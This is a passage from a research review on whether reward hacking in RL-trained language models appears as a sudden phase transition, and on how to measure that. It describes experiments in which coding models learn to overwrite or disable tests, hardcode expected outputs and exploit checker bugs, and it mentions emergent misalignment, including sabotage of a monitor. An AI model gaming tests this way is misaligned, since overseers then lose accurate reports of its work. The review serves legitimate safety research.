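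The strength of this evidence depends on the learning rate during the extra steps. The original runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate toward zero, so the last 100 of 400 steps account for about 2.5 percent of the learning rate summed over the run. Wong and colleagues don't say what schedule they used for the extra steps. If they started again with a schedule that spanned 800 steps, the models had twice as much opportunity to learn the hack, and four of them still didn't. If they continued from step 400 at a learning rate near zero, the models could hardly have changed, even if they would have learned the hack at a higher rate. They also extended only the runs on easy problems, where honest solutions compete most strongly with the hack, so their result can't rule out a late start to hacking in the two CHERRL runs.

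## Coding runs in which the true score collapsed as the strategy changed

A hack can take over without doing measurable harm. In some of Prime Intellect's keyword runs, the hidden word spread while the task score kept rising. The claim that Pan and colleagues made in 2022 requires the true score to fall as the hack rate rises, and a new kind of solution to cause the fall. A few experiments on coding models have recorded both the fall and the new kind of solution.

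### A coding model and its incomplete tests

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests that a program could falsely pass in three known ways. A fuller set of tests measured the true score. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86 during training, while the true pass rate rose to a peak of 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The 2022 simulations showed the same pattern as network size, rather than training time, increased.

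To find out what the model had learned before it began to hack, the researchers showed it the same set of problems with finished solutions at each checkpoint. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass those tests without being correct. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of at least 4 as evidence of the ability. They also looked for directions in the network's internal activations that corresponded to high scores, and tracked these through training. They dated each ability to the step at which its measure reached 0.25.

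| Ability or behavior | Step, from activations | Step, from answers or rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the proxy will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit works | 96 | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | | 164 |

The model's written reasoning changed over the same period. Given a fixed set of hacked solutions, it at first mostly argued that they were correct. It acknowledged that the output was wrong in 11 percent of cases at step 40, and this share rose without a jump to 34 percent at step 80, 52 percent at step 140 and 74 percent at step 200.

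The internal changes seem to have helped cause the hacking. Removing the three directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy without the exploitable tests (0.61 to 0.59). But it didn't make the model honest, and ordinary failures increased, so the researchers don't recommend it as a remedy.

The answers to the three questions also helped forecast hacking. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5 percent, the rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with low combined scores on the questions and 37 percent for those with high scores. A developer who tracked only the hack rate would have treated these checkpoints alike.

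A smaller experiment gives some reason to doubt the value of internal measurements. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic with a bug planted in the checker. Measurements of its activations detected hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of its output. However, the model learned only obvious hacks. Detecting a hack in an output is also easier than forecasting one that hasn't appeared yet, and it was in forecasting that Beigi and colleagues found the extra information.

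### Moving the cutoffs

All of these dates depend on cutoffs, including the ones that define a hack. Beigi and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the true tests. Other cutoffs might have put the dates in a different order.

The order, with the precursors appearing before sustained hacking, looks fairly robust. The hack rate rose from 25 percent around step 164 to about 40 percent at step 180, which is an increase in log-odds of about 0.043 per step. If the log-odds had risen at that pace all along, the hack rate would have reached 5 percent near step 121. Dating the onset of hacking from there would cut the lead of exploit reasoning from 61 steps to 18, but exploit reasoning would still come first. A stricter rule for the precursors wouldn't change the order either, because the model was already giving high-scoring answers to all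 three questions on about 55 percent of examples some 20 steps before sustained hacking began.

The length of the lead means less because it depends on cutoffs for two different quantities, the share of examples on which the model can explain an exploit when asked and the share of its own rollouts in which it uses one, and there is no natural way to match those cutoffs. The measures themselves also produce part of the order, since a model can hardly explain how a solution fools the tests without recognizing that the tests would accept it. The gaps of four to seven steps between activations and answers are meaningful only if the checkpoints were at least that close together.

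Beigi and colleagues compared the combined score with the hack rate on curves averaged over runs. They also pooled 200 checkpoints from before onset, more than a single run could supply in 164 steps. As in the gridworld, the averaged curves can't show how quickly a single run changed.

The fall in true score is harder to attribute to measurement. Each solution's true score was the fraction of true tests it passed, so a program that handled most cases still got most of the score. The fall also began near step 100, long before the official onset of hacking. Solutions that passed the proxy but only some of the true tests became common before outright hacks did. They fitted the proxy's tests too narrowly, but they didn't count as hacks because they still scored above 0.1 on the true tests. The model seems to have gone from general solutions to narrow ones and then to exploits, so the hack rate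 didn't reflect the first part of the decline.

The final hacks exploited specific loopholes and weren't just very poor solutions, although narrow solutions could in principle shade gradually into hacks, with the cutoff at 0.1 creating the distinction. When the researchers later closed two of the three exploits, 85 to 91 percent of the hacks used the one that remained. Programs that were merely getting worse would not have concentrated on the remaining exploit.

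Beigi and colleagues also varied model size, the control variable in the 2022 simulations. After the same amount of training, Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters had hack rates of 8, 48 and 65 percent. Three sizes can't establish the scale threshold the researchers describe, especially when the second model has more than four times as many parameters as the first. In log-odds, the hack rate rises by about 1.1 per doubling between the first two sizes and by 0.7 between the last two, which looks more like steady growth that slows slightly than like a threshold. The smallest model may also have been on the same path as the larger ones, but less far along it when training ended.

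### Changing the reward partway through

At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies on different rewards. In copies with only one exploit left open, use of that exploit rose to between 49 and 61 percent of rollouts within 60 steps. These copies became better at explaining the exploit 12 to 17 steps before they used it more often.

The researchers trained another copy on the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent in 20 steps, and later to 3 percent, but its combined score on the three questions stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the original proxy, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

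Beigi and colleagues describe the return of hacking as 7.5 times faster than its first development, which took 164 steps. Part of that difference arises because the return started from a hack rate of 3 percent. At the pace measured around the first onset, going from 3 to 25 percent would have taken about 55 steps. By that comparison, the return was still substantially faster, at about two and a half times the speed.

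The log-odds of hacking fell by about 0.12 per step under the true reward and rose by about 0.11 per step after the proxy was restored. The model changed strategy at nearly the same speed in both directions as the reward changed, while its knowledge of the exploits stayed the same. The slow part of the original transition was therefore probably learning how the exploits worked. Once the model knew, its behavior could change within a couple of dozen steps, and a low hack rate was a poor measure of how close it was to hacking.

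### Failed hacks, honest attempts and a second exploit

A model can also try one exploit, give it up and later adopt another. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (later retitled *From Rebound to Remedy*), Wu and Tang (2026) recorded this in Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two small models whose honest solutions they capped. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could replace the tests with their own, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

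In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests but gained nothing, because the models wrote genuine tests that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded, as the problems were of medium and hard difficulty. After that they went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that couldn't fail, and these rollouts came to dominate training. Both models went through these three phases with all five seeds.

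By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9 percent of the test problems when it had access to the tests. Without access, it solved 1.2 percent of them, compared with 15.2 percent for a copy that never had access during training. For Llama, the figures were 1.9 and 6.8 percent. Because these figures compare two trained models rather than one model at two times, part of the gap may be progress that the hacking models never made. The hacking models also kept much of their coding ability. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the hacking version of Phi still solved 57.3 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the other version, so its near-total failure on LeetCode problems is due more to a changed habit than to lost knowledge.

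This is good evidence of a change in kind, but finding it required inspecting the programs themselves. The first and third phases both consist of replacing the tests. A graph of attempts to replace the tests would show one behavior that dipped and recovered, but not that the second exploit works differently from the first.

Even so, the third phase doesn't require a sudden discovery. Suppose that at the start 59.9 percent of rollouts are failed replacements, which earn 0.5; 40 percent are honest attempts, which succeed one time in five and earn 1.1 on average; and 0.1 percent are working replacements, which earn 3.5. If each step raises a strategy's logit by a tenth of its reward, honest attempts grow to 59 percent of rollouts by step 15. Working replacements overtake them at step 25 and make up 97 percent by step 40. All three phases appear even though the rewards never change and every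 strategy is present from the start.

Wu and Tang suggest instead that the honest phase taught the models more about what would pass, which let them build a better exploit. The two explanations imply different rollouts in the first few steps. With 256 rollouts per step, a working exploit should appear about once every four steps if it starts in one rollout in a thousand, but not at all if the models have yet to work it out.

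Tighter caps on honest solutions brought hacking back sooner. The exploit, its reward and the starting model were the same throughout, so the model's capability alone can't have determined the step at which hacking took over.

### Plateaus and drops in a number game

Measuring true reward in programming is difficult, because even a full set of tests can miss errors. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a simple arithmetic game. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It writes its expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the check. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, which a short program can determine exactly.

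The researchers first trained eight models on the proxy with no preparation. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. Their true reward stopped improving when they began hacking, but it didn't collapse.

The researchers then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Only about 1.2 percent of the solutions contained cheating. The models began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero, and some then learned to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hack rates above 96 percent, and their true reward dropped when the cheating began. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, although it had trained on the same examples.

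When cheating begins, the true reward can therefore either plateau or drop, which may depend on which problems the model cheats on. If it solves 60 percent of problems and cheats only on the rest, its proxy reward reaches 1 while its true reward stays at 0.6. If it cheats on every problem, its true reward falls to 0. The fine-tuned models were close to the second case. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely hacked and its true reward reached about 0.78, so the version that hacked more than 96 percent of the time evidently cheated on many problems it could have learned to solve.

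The two groups also used different exploits. The unprepared models altered the problem until they could solve it, whereas the fine-tuned ones disabled the check. An exploit that still involves some arithmetic may preserve more of a model's ability to solve problems honestly than one that makes the answer irrelevant. But the groups also contained different models, prepared in different ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

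Within a single run, a model that cheats while still solving the problem can switch to cheating instead of solving it. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used the run_tests() loophole with Qwen3-4B and separately counted rollouts that solved the problem correctly but also tried to override the tests. These attempts became more common alongside outright hacks, which overtook correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. In some runs, the correct answers with an attempted hack later gave way to outright hacks. Once an override reliably earns the reward, a correct solution adds nothing to it, so training no longer maintains the model's ability to solve problems honestly, and some of that ability is lost after the strategy changes.

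The *Countdown-Code* results don't show how abrupt the drops were. Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their curves with a rolling average, which turns even a one-step drop into a slope as wide as the averaging window, and they don't mention repeated seeds. It is more certain that the true reward fell. That reward is all-or-nothing on each problem, but partial credit would not have raised the score of the cheating solution they print, because the model leaves the answer blank.

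### How much honest success there was to lose

Hacking can also surge without any fall in true score. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on software repositories whose tests had known weaknesses. With no countermeasures, hacking stayed rare for 50 steps and met a preregistered criterion for onset at step 72. By the end, the model hacked in 83 percent of attempts on separate tasks, but the share it solved correctly barely changed, from 9.1 percent before reinforcement learning to 9.5 percent after.

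The hacks had mostly replaced failed attempts, so the true score in the first run stayed flat during one of the more abrupt takeovers by hacking on record. A developer watching only that score would have missed the change. The harm is visible only in comparison with another run, in which the researchers repaired the tests whenever the model exploited them. That model solved 19.7 percent of the tasks.

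Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on hard programming problems in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four models for 500 steps, including the 14-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues used, with tests that had the same three weaknesses. In the set of runs where the prompt described these weaknesses, the pass rate on the exploitable tests rose in all four models, while the pass rate on a stricter evaluator stayed near zero. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the true pass rate had instead fallen from 0.49 to 0.12. A likely reason is that the models in the later experiment solved almost none of the hard problems legitimately, so their true pass rate had little room to fall.

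A true score can also fall from the start of training, without any honest period. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), hacks already made up 56 percent of a model's responses when reinforcement learning began. After 20 rounds, they made up 98 percent. The share of responses that the checker accepted had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The changes went in the same direction in all five seeds. This collapse was large, but it is consistent with steady selection and did not require a new strategy. The log-odds of hacking rose by an average of about 0.18 per round.

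The size of a fall in true score is therefore a poor guide to how abruptly the strategy changed. It depends on how often the model succeeded honestly beforehand, whether the hacks replaced those successes or only failures, and which hacks the true score still counts as successes. In a second set of runs, Hu and colleagues taught the models about the test software through training documents instead of the prompt. The Qwen models then passed the strict evaluator some of the time, but mostly by writing the expected answers to the test cases into their programs. The evaluator blocked the three known exploits but gave full credit for this one.

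## Measurements that would separate the two accounts

The true score can fall, stay flat or rise while a hack takes over, so researchers need other measurements to tell whether a transition is sharp. Eight kinds are useful. Some, such as rescoring saved rollouts, take almost no compute, while others require thousands of training runs.

### Rescoring the same rollouts

Rescoring the same rollouts with a continuous metric should remove a jump created by a threshold metric, but not one caused by an abrupt change in the policy. Researchers who saved the rollouts can check this without new training.

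If a jump disappears when the scale changes, that is weaker evidence of an artifact than it seems, because some change of scale will straighten any rising curve. Suppose the hack rate is 2, 3, 5, 90 and 96 percent at five checkpoints. Scoring these rates as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produces a straight line, but only because the scores were chosen to produce one. Smoothness is informative only on a scale that people had a reason to use before they saw the curve. Minutes are such a scale for commute time, because passengers care how long they travel. Log-odds are such a scale for hack rates because, in simple models of training, steady reinforcement raises them at a steady rate.

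In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that doesn't depend on what anyone wants the model to do. It measures how well the best possible classifier could tell which of two settings a model's text came from, on a scale from 0 (the texts are indistinguishable) to 1 (the classifier is always right). When they asked a Mistral chat model whether various numbers were larger than 42, the measure peaked clearly at 42. When they prompted Pythia models with a bare number, it peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upward as two. An abrupt change in output can therefore be real without being a change of strategy.

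Steady reinforcement also produces a peak in this measure. For closely spaced checkpoints, the measure is proportional to the squared spacing times the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter. If the log-odds of a hack rise by s per step, the Fisher information is s²p(1 − p), where p is the hack rate. Like the variance that Prime Intellect tracked, it peaks at a hack rate of 50 percent without any special threshold. Reducing the spacing between checkpoints is a better test. If the change is smooth, halving the spacing cuts the measured difference between neighboring checkpoints to about a quarter, whereas the difference across a true jump stays the same.

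### Saving checkpoints more often

The same comparison works with the hack rate itself. If the rate's log-odds rise by s per step and the rate passes 50 percent midway between two checkpoints Δ steps apart, the rate rises by tanh(sΔ/4) between them.

| Steps between checkpoints | Largest change, s = 0.2 | Largest change, s = 2 | True jump from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1 |
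| 5 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 1 |

With 50 steps between checkpoints, a slower rise, a faster rise and a true jump all look like jumps. Checkpoints ten steps apart show that the slower rise is gradual, but distinguishing the faster rise from a true jump requires measuring at every step. Training proceeds in separate updates, so one step is the shortest possible interval between measurements.

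The position of the checkpoints also matters. If one falls exactly at the midpoint of the slower rise, checkpoints 50 steps apart show two changes of 0.50 instead of one of 0.99, so the same run looks half as abrupt.

Closer spacing makes each change smaller, so noise becomes a bigger problem. With 256 independent rollouts per checkpoint and a hack rate near 50 percent, the difference between two neighbors has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point change in the last row. The remedy that needs the least extra compute is to log the hack rate at every step on the rollouts that training already produces, and to use separate test problems less often. No comparable remedy is available when the control variable is network size.

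A single odd checkpoint can also look like a transition. Arnold and colleagues compared neighboring checkpoints of a Pythia model on short prompts and found three spikes during training. At each spike, the output changed severely at one checkpoint and then returned almost to its earlier behavior, which they confirmed by comparing the checkpoints on either side. Confirming a jump therefore requires several checkpoints on each side of it.

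### Plotting runs separately

Suppose every run switches from honest work to hacking in a single update, but the switches are normally distributed around step 100 with a standard deviation of 40 steps, about the spread that the results in *SimHack* imply. The average hack rate then takes 103 steps to rise from 10 to 90 percent. If each run instead took 22 steps to switch, the average would take about 105, so the averaged curve contains almost no information about how quickly any one run switched.

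Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, quotes a warning from the 1930s that only the study of individual animals gives valid information about behavior. It adds that group averages hide how rapidly many animals go from novice to expert. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist William Estes later cautioned that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average.

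Researchers can plot each existing run separately without doing new ones. Aligning the runs at the onset of hacking and then averaging them can create an artificial jump. If onset is the first measurement above 50 percent, every earlier measurement is at or below 50 percent, so random noise alone would put a step in the average. Researchers can avoid this by using half of each checkpoint's rollouts to identify the onset and plotting only the other half.

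### Looking for policies in between

Suppose the help-desk agent solves half as many problems as it once did. It might answer half of its tickets properly and close the rest unread, or it might skim every ticket and give worse answers to all of them. The average is the same in both cases, but the agent mixes two distinct behaviors in the first and has one intermediate behavior in the second. Distinct behaviors with little between them support the change-in-kind account, while a gradual series of intermediate behaviors supports the measurement account.

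The total variation distance, one of the measures that Arnold and colleagues use, can help tell these cases apart. To calculate it, researchers take the difference between two policies' probabilities for each possible output, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum. If a middle checkpoint only mixes the earlier and later behavior, then

D(before, middle) + D(middle, after) = D(before, after).

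For an agent that goes from answering tickets carefully to not reading them, the distance on the right is 1. If the middle checkpoint skims every ticket, which neither of the others does, each distance on the left is also 1 and the sum is 2. A sum greater than the direct distance means some behavior is more common, or rarer, at the middle checkpoint than at either end.

This calculation is hard to apply to long rollouts because small differences in each token's probability accumulate. Even similar policies can seem almost completely different when researchers compare whole texts. Arnold and colleagues compared only ten tokens of output, and still sampled 1,536 texts per prompt at each checkpoint. For a coding agent, researchers would first have to sort rollouts into categories, which reintroduces cutoffs. Sorting can also miss intermediate cases, such as the narrow solutions that a cutoff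 excluded from the hack rate in Beigi and colleagues' run. Reading a sample of programs from the middle of the transition is slower but would catch these cases.

### Raising and then lowering the control variable

Some systems show hysteresis, meaning that the point at which their behavior switches depends on the direction of the change. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) reports this in a simulated network of nerve cells. The researchers gradually strengthened the connections between the cells, then weakened them again. The network jumped to high activity at a connection strength between 0.31 and 0.32, but didn't fall back until the strength had dropped to about 0.2. Between those values, it could be in either state, depending on its history. The hysteresis disappeared when the network was noisy enough.

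A hysteresis loop is good evidence for two distinct states. A threshold metric can't create such a loop by itself, because it gives a policy the same score however that policy arose.

But a loop can also appear because the agent is slow to adapt. Suppose X is the exploit's reward relative to honest work, and an agent would switch at X = 1 if it adapted instantly, but its log-odds of hacking follow its incentives with a delay of 20 steps. If X changes by 0.01 per step, the agent switches at 1.2 on the way up and at 0.8 on the way down. If X changes by 0.001 per step, it switches at 1.02 and 0.98. Researchers therefore have to repeat the sweep more slowly and check whether the loop shrinks toward zero width.

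This test can't work for training time, which only goes forward, and it makes little sense for network size, because each size is a separate agent. It could work for the size of an exploit's bonus or the strength of a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found a jump in the traffic simulation when they varied a penalty, but they trained separate policies at each strength. Someone could instead train a single policy while slowly strengthening and then weakening the penalty. Even then, a loop might reflect retained knowledge of the exploit rather than two stable strategies. Beigi and colleagues' model still understood its exploits after training on the true reward had nearly eliminated hacking. A policy like that may need less incentive to resume hacking than it needed to start.

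Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for hysteresis in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase misaligned the model. About 40 safe examples reversed most of the effect, and in the third phase the model stayed aligned despite the risky advice, so its history seemed to have made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

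### Comparing systems of different sizes

In physics, a phase transition narrows as the system grows, whereas a crossover keeps its width. Finite-size scaling, the analysis of how a transition changes with size, requires a size that researchers can increase without changing the kind of system they are studying.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a network's width, depth and parameter count don't meet this requirement, because changing them produces a different kind of model. By that standard, the 2022 sweep over network size could not have served as a finite-size test, no matter how many networks it included. Bi, Zhang and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and changed the task. They trained a small transformer to add modulo a prime number, which is like adding hours on a clock with that many hours. The prime was the size,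 and the control variable was the share of all possible sums used in training. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions, which increases when the network finds the general rule.

The first sweep covered 13 primes between 53 and 251 and ten training shares, with 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 networks in total. Each set of 50 took two to four hours, so the sweep required 260 to 520 hours. Later runs added 3,300 networks, using primes up to 397 and training shares close to the transition.

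The rise in the order parameter became steeper as the prime grew. The researchers also calculated a ratio called the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets indicate averages over seeds. At a phase transition, curves of U for systems of different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near a training share of 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in the second. The variation between seeds also grew with the prime in a way that fitted a power law better than a curve that levels off, as it would in a crossover. If each of the 13 primes contributed one data point, the reported advantage in the first sweep means that the power law's squared error was about 2.4 times smaller.

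This is much better evidence than a steep curve at one size, partly because Bi and colleagues state which results would have counted against a transition. But their primes span less than a factor of ten, and they compared the power law with only one formula that levels off. They also could not tell whether the transition was first-order or second-order. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) shows how quickly the number of runs grows. It used 210 runs to locate a threshold in one training setting, and ten seeds at each of nine combinations of that setting with network size. It still describes this grid of combinations as insufficient for a full finite-size analysis.

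In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) varied size by training restricted Boltzmann machines on handwritten digits at several image resolutions. These are simple networks that learn to generate data like their training examples. Near the first transition, fluctuations in the networks' output grew with image size, closely following a theoretical curve whose only adjustable value was the critical point. A network trained on photographs of faces also showed hysteresis when the researchers pushed it toward and away from a pattern it had learned. Something close to a phase transition in the strict sense can therefore occur during training, at least in networks simple enough for physicists to analyze.

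No comparable test exists for reward hacking. Researchers could start with the highway merge, lengthening the road and adding cars in proportion. If the transition narrowed, they would have to rule out the simpler explanation that larger systems may learn faster, which would shorten every stage of training. A fairer measure is the time the hack takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, divided by the time it takes to reach 50 percent. If the log-odds rise steadily from a starting rate of one in a thousand, this ratio is 0.64 whatever the speed of learning. But it falls to 0.32 if the starting rate is one in a million, so researchers would also need to check that the hack was equally common at the start in systems of every size.

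### Forecasting with and without a break

If a hack spreads by steady reinforcement, a smooth model fitted to early data should predict when it becomes the dominant behavior. If the agent instead discovers something new during training, the forecast should fail at the discovery, and a model with a breakpoint should fit the whole run better than a smooth one.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, made this comparison for people. They analyzed 25,280 learning curves of 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. Psychologists had long described practice with a single smooth power law, which fits averaged curves. Several power laws joined at breakpoints fit individual curves significantly better, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Performance typically dropped briefly at a breakpoint and then surpassed its earlier level, as expected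 if people were switching to a better strategy.

The penalty is necessary because a model with more parameters always fits past data at least as well. Predicting data not used to fit the model is a stricter test, although a breakpoint model has no advantage until after the break. To run this test, researchers would refit both models as training proceeds and check which one better predicts the next 20 or 50 steps.

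Even a small amount of data can give a useful forecast. Suppose the hack rate starts at 1 percent, its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, and each step has 256 independent rollouts. After 20 steps, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.016. The forecast would put the takeover at step 46, with a plausible range from about step 38 to step 60. The range is wider if rollouts for the same prompt tend to behave alike.

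A failed forecast doesn't prove that there was a break. The smooth model may have had the wrong shape, as a straight line in log-odds does when growth speeds up. Or the hack rate may have lacked the relevant information, in which case another measurement might have predicted the rise. In Beigi and colleagues' curves, which are averaged over runs, a combined score for the model's understanding of exploits passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was about 0.15, and within about 20 steps when it reached 0.55.

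### Checking whether separate measures change together

An artifact of one metric should affect only that metric, whereas a reorganization of the policy should change several measures at once. Simultaneous changes are therefore good evidence of a real transition, but only if the measures are independent.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* relies on this argument. Besides measuring word length, the researchers counted the correct and incorrect words in each 21-word stretch of generated text. They divided the variance of each count by its mean, a ratio that is 1 for events that occur rarely and independently. Early in training, the ratio was near 1 for correct words and lower for incorrect ones. Later this reversed. The researchers treat the reversal as a sign of reorganization and note that the counts' divergence from a Poisson distribution changed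 in the same part of training.

Simple arithmetic would produce the same reversal. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As the model improves, q rises, so the first ratio falls from near 1 and the second rises toward 1. The divergence from a Poisson distribution also changes with q, in the direction the researchers report. These measures therefore largely reflect one quantity, the share of correct words. The arithmetic doesn't explain the brief irregularities around epochs 230 to 250, but because the measures come from the same counts, a disturbance in one would probably appear in the others.

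With reward hacking, researchers can compare measures that have less in common. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. During training, they also measured whether the model would sabotage a monitoring system, frame a colleague for a crime, or behave badly in simulated conversations. Misalignment rose as hacking began. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, so training time alone can't explain the increase.

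The timing is still weak evidence of a single, sudden reorganization. Because the tests were wrong, correct solutions generally received no reward. The model learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts, so it would have changed little until some of them hacked. Jose and Stastny point out that the model practically stopped updating once almost all of them hacked. Nearly all of its learning therefore happened while hacking was spreading, and anything that training changed, related to hacking or not, would have changed then.

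Other features of the experiment also make separate changes look simultaneous. Training lasted only 24 steps, and the researchers measured hacking and misalignment at the same checkpoints, so changes a few steps apart could fall between the same two checkpoints. The plotted curves are averages over runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all three kinds of misalignment.

An intervention is more informative than the timing of hacking and misalignment. The two usually increase together in this setting, but when Jose and Stastny added an instruction that described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack while its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never hacked.

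### Is emergent misalignment a sharp transition?

In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples instead of earning rewards, misalignment often appears later than the skill it comes from. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on programs with hidden security flaws and tested checkpoints throughout training. Models that became misaligned had, on average, acquired 93 percent of the coding skill before misalignment appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment hardly changed until step 8 and then fell sharply.

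That date depends on a threshold, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only when it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. One run of a base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 ended 1.34 points worse on a ten-point scale and didn't count, while a run of a smaller Qwen model ended 1.00 point worse and did. With more test answers, the researchers could have detected smaller declines and might have dated the onset earlier. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, so it is risky to infer a typical onset time from any single run.

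*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more gradual pattern. In most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. Both results can be right, since the loss can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered the task. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, so misalignment that changed smoothly with loss could still appear to jump when plotted against training steps.

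Measurements of a model's weights might settle the question if they showed an abrupt change just as misalignment rose. Earlier researchers had reported an abrupt change in small trainable adapters added to a model whose other weights stayed fixed. Rao and colleagues looked for it by comparing the direction in which an adapter's weights were moving just before and just after each training step. They found a sudden turn near step 200 in the first phase of training, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and no comparable turn appeared in the later phases. The direction fluctuated throughout training, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

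This is evidence against one proposed signature of a transition, not against transitions in general. Rao and colleagues studied a single model and don't say how many seeds they used. They also used cutoffs to measure behavior, counting an answer as misaligned only if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The judge had scored every answer, so plotting the average alignment score at each checkpoint would have shown whether the model's behavior changed as abruptly as the misalignment rate did.
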